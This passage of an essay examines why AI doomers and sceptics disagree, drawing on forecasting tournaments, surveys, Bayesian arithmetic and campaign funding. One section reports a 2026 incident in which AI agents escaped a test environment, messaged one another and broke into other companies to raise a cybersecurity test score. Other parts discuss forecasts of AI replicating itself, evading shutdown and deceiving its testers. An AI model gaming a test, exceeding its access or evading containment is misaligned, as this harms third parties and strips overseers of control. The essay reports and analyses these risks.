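|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can plan its own replication, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second larger than the first | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |
| An AI swings an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 2% | 1% | 20% |
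| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 30% | 0.2% | 30% |

(All figures are group medians.)

The median sceptic started at about 0.1%. Even the most alarming of these events would raise that tenfold, to about 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's 20%.

The concerned group had reason to think that the sceptics would learn more from events than they expected to. FRI calculated that, if the concerned group's probability was right, the replication question would be about 120 times as informative to the median sceptic as it would be under the sceptics' own probability, because the sceptics had thought a positive finding so unlikely.

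### How the early forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in FRI's 2022 tournament had answers. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests, and both groups had expected less progress than occurred. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

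| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same improvement in language models, so the evidence is probably much closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

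The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and those who studied AI happened to be right.

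Across all the questions that have been resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. FRI found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. The accuracy scores cover energy and weapons as well as AI, so they don't show whether the best forecasters of AI were the most worried.

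A superforecaster can admit underestimating AI without becoming a doomer. The sceptics in the 2023 experiment already gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. Faster progress meant it might arrive earlier than they had thought, but they had other reasons for doubting that it would kill everyone.

### Timelines and P(doom) are different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now regularly surveys a large panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale like the one on the posters at The Curve. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between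 them roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

FRI hadn't asked the two groups to persuade each other, so the news and their own experience of AI probably contributed more to this change than argument did. Most people moved very little, though. Three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up and 11% went down by more than a level.

The superforecasters now give earlier dates than the experts on some questions about timing. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

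These results don't measure how much people fear AI. Andreessen and Yudkowsky could both put AI at the top of the scale, Andreessen because he expects abundance and Yudkowsky because he expects extinction. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the dangers of AI in its next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A global catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

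These figures show how a change in timelines can affect P(doom). Suppose someone accepts both and thinks no other scenario is possible. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her P(doom) is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6%. If she raises that chance to 50% after seeing a run of impressive new models, her P(doom) rises to 6%, although she has heard no new argument about alignment. A sceptic who started with much lower figures for both scenarios would still have a low P(doom) after the same change.

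Any average of 2% and 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's experts gave for an AI catastrophe in 2022. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the new panel has different members, including economists and policy researchers, and FRI asked the question differently. No good like-for-like measure exists of whether long-range risk estimates have changed since 2022.

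The panel was much more worried about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Someone who already expects an accident on that scale has little reason to change their mind after a lesser one. Some panellists also expected such accidents to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, so an alarming incident could partly reassure them.

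### What each side made of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had said it felt like an expert with a doctorate in every subject. Many users were disappointed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* then reported on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had before, but were just as committed to their cause. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner thought AGI would be an urgent problem even if it were 30 years away.

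Russell is right about the logic, because the argument about goals and control doesn't depend on a date. Sacks and Krishnan had a better case against the scenario in *AI 2027*, which does have dates, and by November Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast to a later date. But a slower schedule should make a doomer somewhat less worried if more time means more safety research. A doomer who would have worried more if GPT-5 had been a great leap also has to worry less when it disappoints. Suppose Mira had thought there was an even chance of a great leap, and would have raised her P(doom) from 40% to 44% if it happened. To be consistent, she has to lower it to 36% after a disappointment.

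GPT-5 was also a poor guide to the pace of progress. FRI's panel expected more of AI the following spring than it had around the time of the release. When the spring survey began, the best AI systems could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model. Both camps would have judged the trend better if they had waited for several models.

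Hinton told the interviewer that the biggest change in recent years was in who was worried. He mentioned Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as someone hard to dismiss. This fits FRI's finding that both groups would learn most from seeing people they trust change their minds. An incident could therefore have its largest effect through the people who react to it.

### The summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did it to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one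 another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported several other cases of agents going online without permission.

Doomers could cite this as a real example of Russell's coffee robot, since a harmless goal, a test score, had led to harmful actions that nobody asked for. A sceptic could answer that the test was about hacking, so it was unsurprising that badly confined agents hacked, and that people found the agents and stopped them. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the two sides had not agreed beforehand how much such an incident should count.

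A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) noted that they included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

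The letter asks for the ability to slow down if necessary, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. An employee with a P(doom) of 2% could sign it as insurance, and so could someone who wants rapid progress now but worries about the later stages. The signatures show that many insiders want that ability, but not how many of them had changed their minds since July.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter "noticeably increases my hope that we will manage to not die". Three of the concerned participants in FRI's experiment had reacted similarly in 2023, when governments began to take AI more seriously. An incident can therefore narrow the gap by making doomers less worried, if it produces a strong enough response.

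### Who changed position

Altman came closest to changing sides. Axios calls him a leading proponent of acceleration and reports that the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could strengthen its defences against the new capabilities. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models after more problems with its agents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

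These pauses cost money, so they are better evidence of a real change than a statement would be. But Altman was never the kind of accelerationist Andreessen is. He signed the Asilomar principles in 2017 and the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. He changed his mind about what to do, and the reason he gave concerns security more than extinction, so we can infer little from it about his P(doom).

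Amodei mostly restated a fear he already had, but he asked for more to be done about it. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), Altman promised to match that commitment. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he hadn't changed his mind, since he had feared superintelligence since at least 2015 and signed the pause letter in 2023.

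Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more reserved, suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can take a danger seriously and still oppose collective limits. Doomers would reply that a company can risk such a delay only while its rivals aren't too far ahead.

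Trump rejected new guardrails in mid-September, writing that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). Two weeks later, he promised never to "stifle" AI the same day he signed the voluntary accord with company leaders. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, so he accepted some oversight in practice while rejecting the case for a slowdown. Jensen Huang also kept to his position and urged light regulation.

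Parts of the administration became more hostile. TPR reports that the administration has targeted effective altruism for criticism since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and quotes a Defense Department post that begins "Americanism, not effective altruism". This hostility followed a worried researcher's public accusation, and the break-in itself seems to have caused much less of it. Opponents may find a machine's misbehaviour easier to accept as evidence than a warning from someone they already distrust.

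No founder of e/acc or partner at Andreessen Horowitz seems to have announced a change of mind like Altman's. The attack also didn't move Prakash Narayanan, Shapira's accelerationist opponent, since he already expected much crazier events.

### Has the replication crux been met?

The attack sounds like the event that FRI's participants had named as their best convergent crux, but the question's terms are demanding. By 31 December 2030, METR or a project with similar aims has to conclude that the most advanced AI models have three abilities:

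- They can make detailed, workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help.
- They can independently obtain the physical, digital or other resources they need to run and to replicate.
- Once loose in the real world, they can stop people from switching them off.

The evaluators must see these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely resemble it, and they judge effectiveness by their own standards. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, or a similar group chosen by the organisers, decide whether a project's aims are close enough to METR's. If qualifying projects disagree, a panel of experts tries to establish what most of them believe.

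July's events fit these terms only in part. Gaining access to other companies' computers could count as obtaining digital resources. But a system could break into a company without having a workable plan for replication, and escape from a test environment without being able to survive an attempt to shut it down. METR's investigation of an incident would count as a yes only if it established all three abilities.

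The attack alone therefore doesn't meet the crux. Another evaluation could still meet it before the deadline at the end of 2030, so nobody can record a final no until then. An accelerationist might also object to having Open Philanthropy as a referee.

The attack comes closer to meeting the conditions of another FRI question, the last in the first table above. That question is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after the system shows one of several kinds of power-seeking behaviour, including autonomous hacking. OpenAI moved to contain its agents, so the answer may depend on whether "system" means the running agents or the model behind them.

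If stopping the agents counts, an event that the median sceptic gave a 5% chance has happened years before the deadline. But the median sceptic gave a P(doom) of only 0.2% if it happened, against 0.12% if it didn't. For the concerned group, the figures were 30% and about 18%. By their own forecasts, then, the sceptics should be surprised but not much more afraid.

One of them, James, had explained why in 2023. He thought that even a positive finding on replication would lead people to work harder on alignment and safeguards. The letter and the pauses are some evidence for his prediction, though it is too early to know whether they will make AI safer.

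### Other causes of the shift

The July incident was one of several possible causes. The employees' letter opens with the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, which is a forecast rather than a reaction to a break-in. TPR credits Coxon's resignation with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. Amodei argued in his essay that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". All this happened within eight weeks, so the order of events can't show which cause mattered most.

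The companies also had commercial reasons to call for restraint. OpenAI needed to reassure customers and regulators after its agents had attacked other businesses. A slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the leading companies, as Andreessen's theory of "Bootleggers" would predict. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a separate industry letter that summer defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. In its own statement, Anthropic called for action against rivals that train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Such action would help Anthropic's business as well as its security.

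This suspicion doesn't explain everything. OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter although its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded a campaign fund that opposes supporters of AI regulation. Hundreds of signatories work for companies whose value could fall if development slowed. Huang has an interest in avoiding a slowdown, because Nvidia sells more chips without one. Motive is therefore no better a reason to dismiss the people who called for restraint than those who rejected it.

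Earlier arguments probably shaped the response too. Many of the people involved had heard for years that AI systems might pursue a goal by harmful means, so when some systems did, these people already had an explanation and a list of possible remedies. The language of the response spread from the employees to their bosses. The employees' letter was called "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei used nearly the same words for his title seven weeks later, and Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier".

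Someone without that background could treat the same event as an ordinary security failure. The sceptics in FRI's experiment had said they wanted demonstrations that confirmed existing theory, so the theory had to exist first. FRI's last survey about catastrophe closed six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. FRI could get a better idea of how much the events of July changed people's views by asking the same panel those questions again.

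## Explaining the divide by different starting assumptions

People who already held different beliefs could interpret the break-in at Hugging Face differently without any of them reasoning badly. On this view, doomers and their opponents are mostly competent thinkers who start from different premises. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" by whether they concern definitions, facts, causes or morals.

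A theorem by Robert Aumann gives some reason to look for different starting assumptions. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current beliefs are common knowledge between them, those beliefs must be the same. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cautions, however, that people in real disputes may not start with the same probabilities. The two groups in FRI's 2023 experiment discussed their forecasts for eight weeks and still finished about 20 percentage points apart. Either they had started from different probabilities, or some of them weren't fully rational, or they doubted that the others were.

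### Which precedent to trust

Rosenberg and colleagues' fourth hypothesis was that the groups differed over more than AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

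Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. For the concerned participants, it was that people would keep surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

Neither precedent fits very well. Mammoths didn't design humans or get to test a few of them first, as people can with AI. But humans have survived this long in a world where nothing else could out-think them, so their survival is little evidence of what happens when something can.

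The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theory. A sceptic with the alias Blake thought that "reality usually overwhelms theory", and others distrusted any forecast that depended on a long series of steps. Wesley, who was in the concerned group, didn't think the argument was long. He argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and that they don't know how to control what it would want.

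Another concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that the two groups were multiplying the probabilities of different events. Sceptics listed the events that would all have to happen for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the events that would all have to happen for it to survive. For example, there might be five safeguards, such as alignment research, safety tests, rival AI systems, alert governments and the difficulty of killing everyone, each with an 80% chance of working, independently of the rest. If extinction requires all five to fail, its probability is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If one failure is enough, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

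Two people could therefore agree about every safeguard and still differ by 67 percentage points in their estimates of the risk. Both extremes are hard to defend, though. Humanity could survive useless safety tests if the system turned out to be harmless anyway. Safeguards also don't fail independently. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a system able to deceive its testers and outwit everyone else, would defeat all five, the risk is at least 5%. People can argue about how safeguards depend on one another, so this premise is more open to discussion than the word "worldview" suggests.

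A similar disagreement lay behind the argument about an AI's goals. Sceptics said that few of the goals an AI might have involve killing people. One sceptic, Gus, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought other sceptics might find this high. Concerned participants replied with the instrumental convergence argument, which applies to nearly any ambitious goal. There are no data on superintelligences, so each side relied on its own sense of what is normal.

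### Whose change of mind counts

FRI's questions about peers gave the clearest sign that trust was one of these premises. FRI asked whether particular groups would change their minds about AI risk by 2030, and calculated each question's value of information as a share of the maximum possible value.

| Who changes their mind | Value to the median sceptic | Value to the median concerned participant |
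|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.15% of the maximum | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers | 0% | 2.43% |

People may be deferring to their social or intellectual peers, or they may be treating those peers as a source of information. If careful people you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something surprising, and it would probably convince you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they haven't separated the two. An experiment could do so by showing some participants only their peers' new estimates and others only the reasons, with no names attached.

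Even if the participants were only looking for information, the result is discouraging for dialogue. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the fact that a discovery had alarmed every alignment researcher, unless it had also persuaded some superforecasters. Discounting people whose judgement you doubt is sensible, but it lets each camp dismiss the other's experts without looking at what changed their minds.

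### Two models of how AI changes the world

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with the *AI 2027* team about how advances in AI lead to changes in society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their main claim is that a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from any effect on society. A company has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene after a laboratory has built the model. An AI that improved its own design couldn't remove these obstacles, because they lie outside the AI.

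That is why they hardly discussed recursive self-improvement in their original essay, which surprised Scott Alexander, who regards it as a crux. They and Alexander also meant different things by human ability. They had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible brains for forecasting. But they were counting what people can do with their tools, so the limits of the unaided brain didn't bear on their prediction. They read his reply several times and still couldn't work out where they agreed with him. Their definition does make the prediction more likely to come true, however, because an AI that was good at forecasting could also help the people it was competing with.

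They argue that it is hard to find a middle position between their view and *AI 2027*, because a mixture of the two may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". For example, if one model implies that AI will run most of the economy by 2035 and the other implies 2085, the average is 2060, a date neither model supports. The slower model would be wrong if AI was running most of the economy in 2035. If little had changed by 2045, the faster model would be wrong, and the best forecast would then be 2085.

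Someone who can't decide between the models can coherently give each a 50% chance. They would then need plans that work in either future, and a plan designed for 2060 might suit neither.

Kapoor and Narayanan also leave more room for a middle position than they suggest. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. Someone could therefore expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals and law firms and still fear that nobody will be able to control it. Someone else could think that outside obstacles will slow most industries but not the AI companies' own research. In the joint essay, the two teams had agreed on near-term forecasts and several policies despite their different models.

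The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. People who think it is spreading at record speed cite the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained in about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that access isn't the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day, although GPT-5 later increased that share. Kapoor and Narayanan also write that each side seems to become more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence arrives. The sides disagree partly because they are measuring different things, so they could settle some of the dispute by agreeing on what counts as adoption.

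### How the same evidence can widen the gap

People who start from different probabilities can respond correctly to the same evidence and end up further apart. For example, two people might start at 0.12% and 20%, the final medians in FRI's experiment, and both accept a piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if doom is coming than if it isn't. This evidence is hypothetical, and no real finding is known to be that informative.

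The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of doom divided by the probability of no doom. Each person multiplies their odds by ten to account for the evidence. The sceptic's odds rise from 0.0012 to 0.012, which is a probability of about 1.2%. The worried person's rise from 0.25 to 2.5, or about 71%. The worried person's odds are still 208 times the sceptic's, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

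| Evidence that both accept | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reassuring piece, ten times likelier without doom | 0.01% | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| One alarming piece | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| Two | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| Three | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |
| Four | 92% | 99.96% | 8 |

(Each piece is independent of the others.)

Alarming evidence eventually brings the two people's views together, but first it pushes them much further apart. A single piece of reassuring evidence nearly closes the gap. After the first two alarming discoveries, an observer would conclude that the dispute was getting worse and that someone was being stubborn, even though both people had changed their minds by exactly the right amount.

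A similar pattern appears in FRI's data. If the METR question about replication came out positive, the forecast of Flint, a sceptic, would rise from 1.1% to 1.3%, and that of Riley, from the concerned group, would rise from 30% to 35%. Riley's change is 25 times as large in percentage points. But Flint's odds would rise by a factor of about 1.18 and Riley's by about 1.26, so they nearly agree about how much the finding should shift the odds.

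Other pairs disagree even about that. On the same question, Blake would multiply his odds by 1.1 and Yael would multiply hers by nearly 1.5. In the illustration, suppose the worried person still thinks the evidence is ten times likelier if doom is coming, but the sceptic thinks it is only twice as likely. The worried person again goes to 71%, while the sceptic goes from 0.12% to 0.24%. The worried person's odds are now 1,040 times the sceptic's. If the sceptic thinks that a frightening incident will make people more careful, and so is less likely in a world heading for doom, the two will move in opposite directions after the same news.

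A disagreement of this kind can also narrow the gap. Suppose the worried person had already expected the event and learns nothing from it, while the sceptic still multiplies the odds by ten. They would finish at 20% and 1.2%, with odds only 21 times apart.

People may weigh evidence differently because they imagine different events. Alex Lawsen, who commented on the 2023 study, pointed out that this can happen with a question such as whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a program that only technically meets the wording. They would give different answers about how the event would change their views, even though they might react identically if they saw the same event.

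Kapoor and Narayanan give an example of evidence that matters to only one side. They thought it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. Their theory predicts that AI's effects will come slowly even if its abilities improve rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a brilliant one should change anyone's confidence in it. Both should matter a great deal to someone whose forecast depends on fast progress in the lab. It can be reasonable to discount new models this way, but it also means that most of the news AI companies produce can't count against the theory.

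### Do scientists elsewhere converge?

Different premises can explain almost any lasting disagreement after the fact, so this explanation needs independent evidence. FRI discarded only thirteen conditional forecasts, about 2% of the total, for logical inconsistency. That fits the idea that participants mostly reasoned competently, though consistent forecasts can still be biased.

Another test is whether opponents in other fields do better. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five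 complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

By that standard, the AI experiment was less of a failure than it seems. Most of FRI's participants also changed their forecasts, though often only slightly or because of the news. The scholars were describing their own projects from memory, and all of those projects were finished or nearly finished. Including people who had given up in frustration would probably have made the record in other sciences look worse.

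Stronger convergence is possible when opponents can run a good test. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) brought together researchers who disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to a minority in their own community. A language model organised the competing claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers turned into two preregistered studies. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

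Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, tested three rival ideas about whether political views affect how readily people respond to evidence. They were able to run their tests on 6,181 Americans in two studies, whereas doomers and accelerationists have no superintelligence on which to test their rival ideas.

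Research on consciousness is a closer comparison because its theories differ widely in what they try to explain. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from one project in that field, describes how hard it is to find an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction. Some theories can make a prediction only with extra assumptions, and then with little confidence. The experiment may also test only a minor part of a theory. FRI's participants had much the same trouble finding events before 2030 that would bear on what a superintelligence might do decades later.

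These comparisons support the idea that opponents keep disagreeing when they lack a test both sides accept. They don't show that different premises fully explain the divide, because the researchers who argued about faces also had less money, status and political power at stake than people who argue about AI.

### Does ignorance explain it better?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that expected it to become an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least worried. If that is because they haven't heard the other side's arguments, different starting assumptions explain less of the divide.

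Some 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field reports in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit that figure. But the survey can't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because worried people may seek out the arguments, or may be drawn to an AI safety course that then teaches them the vocabulary. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship.

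FRI's experiment is better evidence on this point, because its sceptics learned the worried side's arguments well and hardly changed their forecasts. But FRI had picked them partly for their skill in defending low forecasts, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. At the Harvard book event, the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Ignorance therefore probably explains some of the disagreement among newcomers, but much less among people who have studied the question for weeks.

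Field's results also count a little against the doomers, since the most worried experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The survey also provides rare data on people who want AI faster. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 in agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Those who wanted AGI soon were therefore more confident that AI could be controlled, a belief that evidence could change.

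### Is the taste for theory special to AI?

Rosenberg and colleagues don't know whether the concerned group would also favour theory over precedent on other subjects. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this question mattered a great deal. If people trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

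Another reader explained this more charitably. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, so they will sound more theoretical whatever their general habits. This seems right about how doomers argue, but it doesn't make a theoretical argument more reliable.

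FRI could find out by giving both groups questions in fields such as economics or medicine where a plausible theory contradicts the historical trend. It could then see whether the same people favoured theory each time, and whether they were right. Rosenberg and colleagues also wonder whether personality contributes to the divide. Their sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, while some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. With only 22 people, this is very weak evidence.

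Distrust of theory also can't explain why doomers disagree with the founders of e/acc, whose argument from physics is at least as speculative as anything in the doomers' case. The more important difference between these two groups may be moral.

### What a single number hides

Part of the divide may come from asking everybody for P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the figure into four component probabilities, but fills them in with rough guesses chosen to match experts' existing estimates. The components therefore can't explain why one expert says 1% and another says 50%.

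In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown's CSET, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so Belief, the support the evidence gives to rolling a star, is 1/6. Up to four sides might have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If someone insists on a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that answer leaves out that you haven't seen half the die.

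Lohn suggests dividing an expert's view into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). He calculates the probability of catastrophe as *C*/(*C* + *N*). He shows that FRI's two groups could have had the same *C* even though one group's probability was 250 times the other's.

| | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
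| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

The groups' actual arguments suggest that these were not their real views, as Lohn acknowledges. The concerned participants thought the fate of other species was positive evidence of danger. If the groups had held these views, they would have agreed about how strong the case for catastrophe is. The sceptics would have thought they had good evidence against it, and the concerned group would have thought that almost nobody knew anything.

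The example also depends on his formula, which ignores *I*. If we instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the sceptics' probability would be 25% and the concerned group's would be 50%. People who believed they were that ignorant would have no obvious reason to estimate 0.1%.

The distinction matters more when someone combines the views of several experts. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If those percentages represent confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives about 4% and another gives 3%. A government that knew only the two original numbers couldn't tell which calculation to use.

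Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can give strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. Belief and Plausibility also don't by themselves give someone deciding on a pause a way to weigh the risk against the downsides of delay. He wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Two people who both say 20% might answer these questions very differently. One might expect more research to change the number, and the other might think the important evidence is already available.

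## Explaining the divide by money, politics and reputation

A rival explanation for the divide is that anyone who changes sides risks losing money, office or friends. Many prominent doomers and accelerationists have something to lose, though different starting assumptions could keep people apart even without such risks.

Suppose Tom, the hypothetical investor, comes to think that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, including him, and that a slowdown would halve that risk. If his speaking out raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, it cuts his own risk of death by 0.00001 × 0.025, or one in four million. Even if he values his life at $10 million, that reduction is worth only $2.50 to him, and losing a single client would cost him far more. An investor who thought only of himself would therefore stay quiet whatever he believed. Mira, by contrast, might lose a job at a safety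 organisation if her estimate fell to 2% and she said so.

### Two campaign networks

Election spending is the easiest money to trace because American super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, must name their donors. One of these, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Leading the Future (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it had raised $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on official filings, puts the network's total at $80.8 million. More than nine tenths of that came from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them.

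Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later. Its lead super PAC had raised $4.9 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026), and about $3.2 million of that came from Anthropic staff, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. But most of the network's money comes through Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. In July, Anthropic (2026) said it had given the non-profit $40 million on condition that none of it be used to influence elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because money for the non-profit's other work frees other donations for campaigns.

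| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending for or against candidates, from official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
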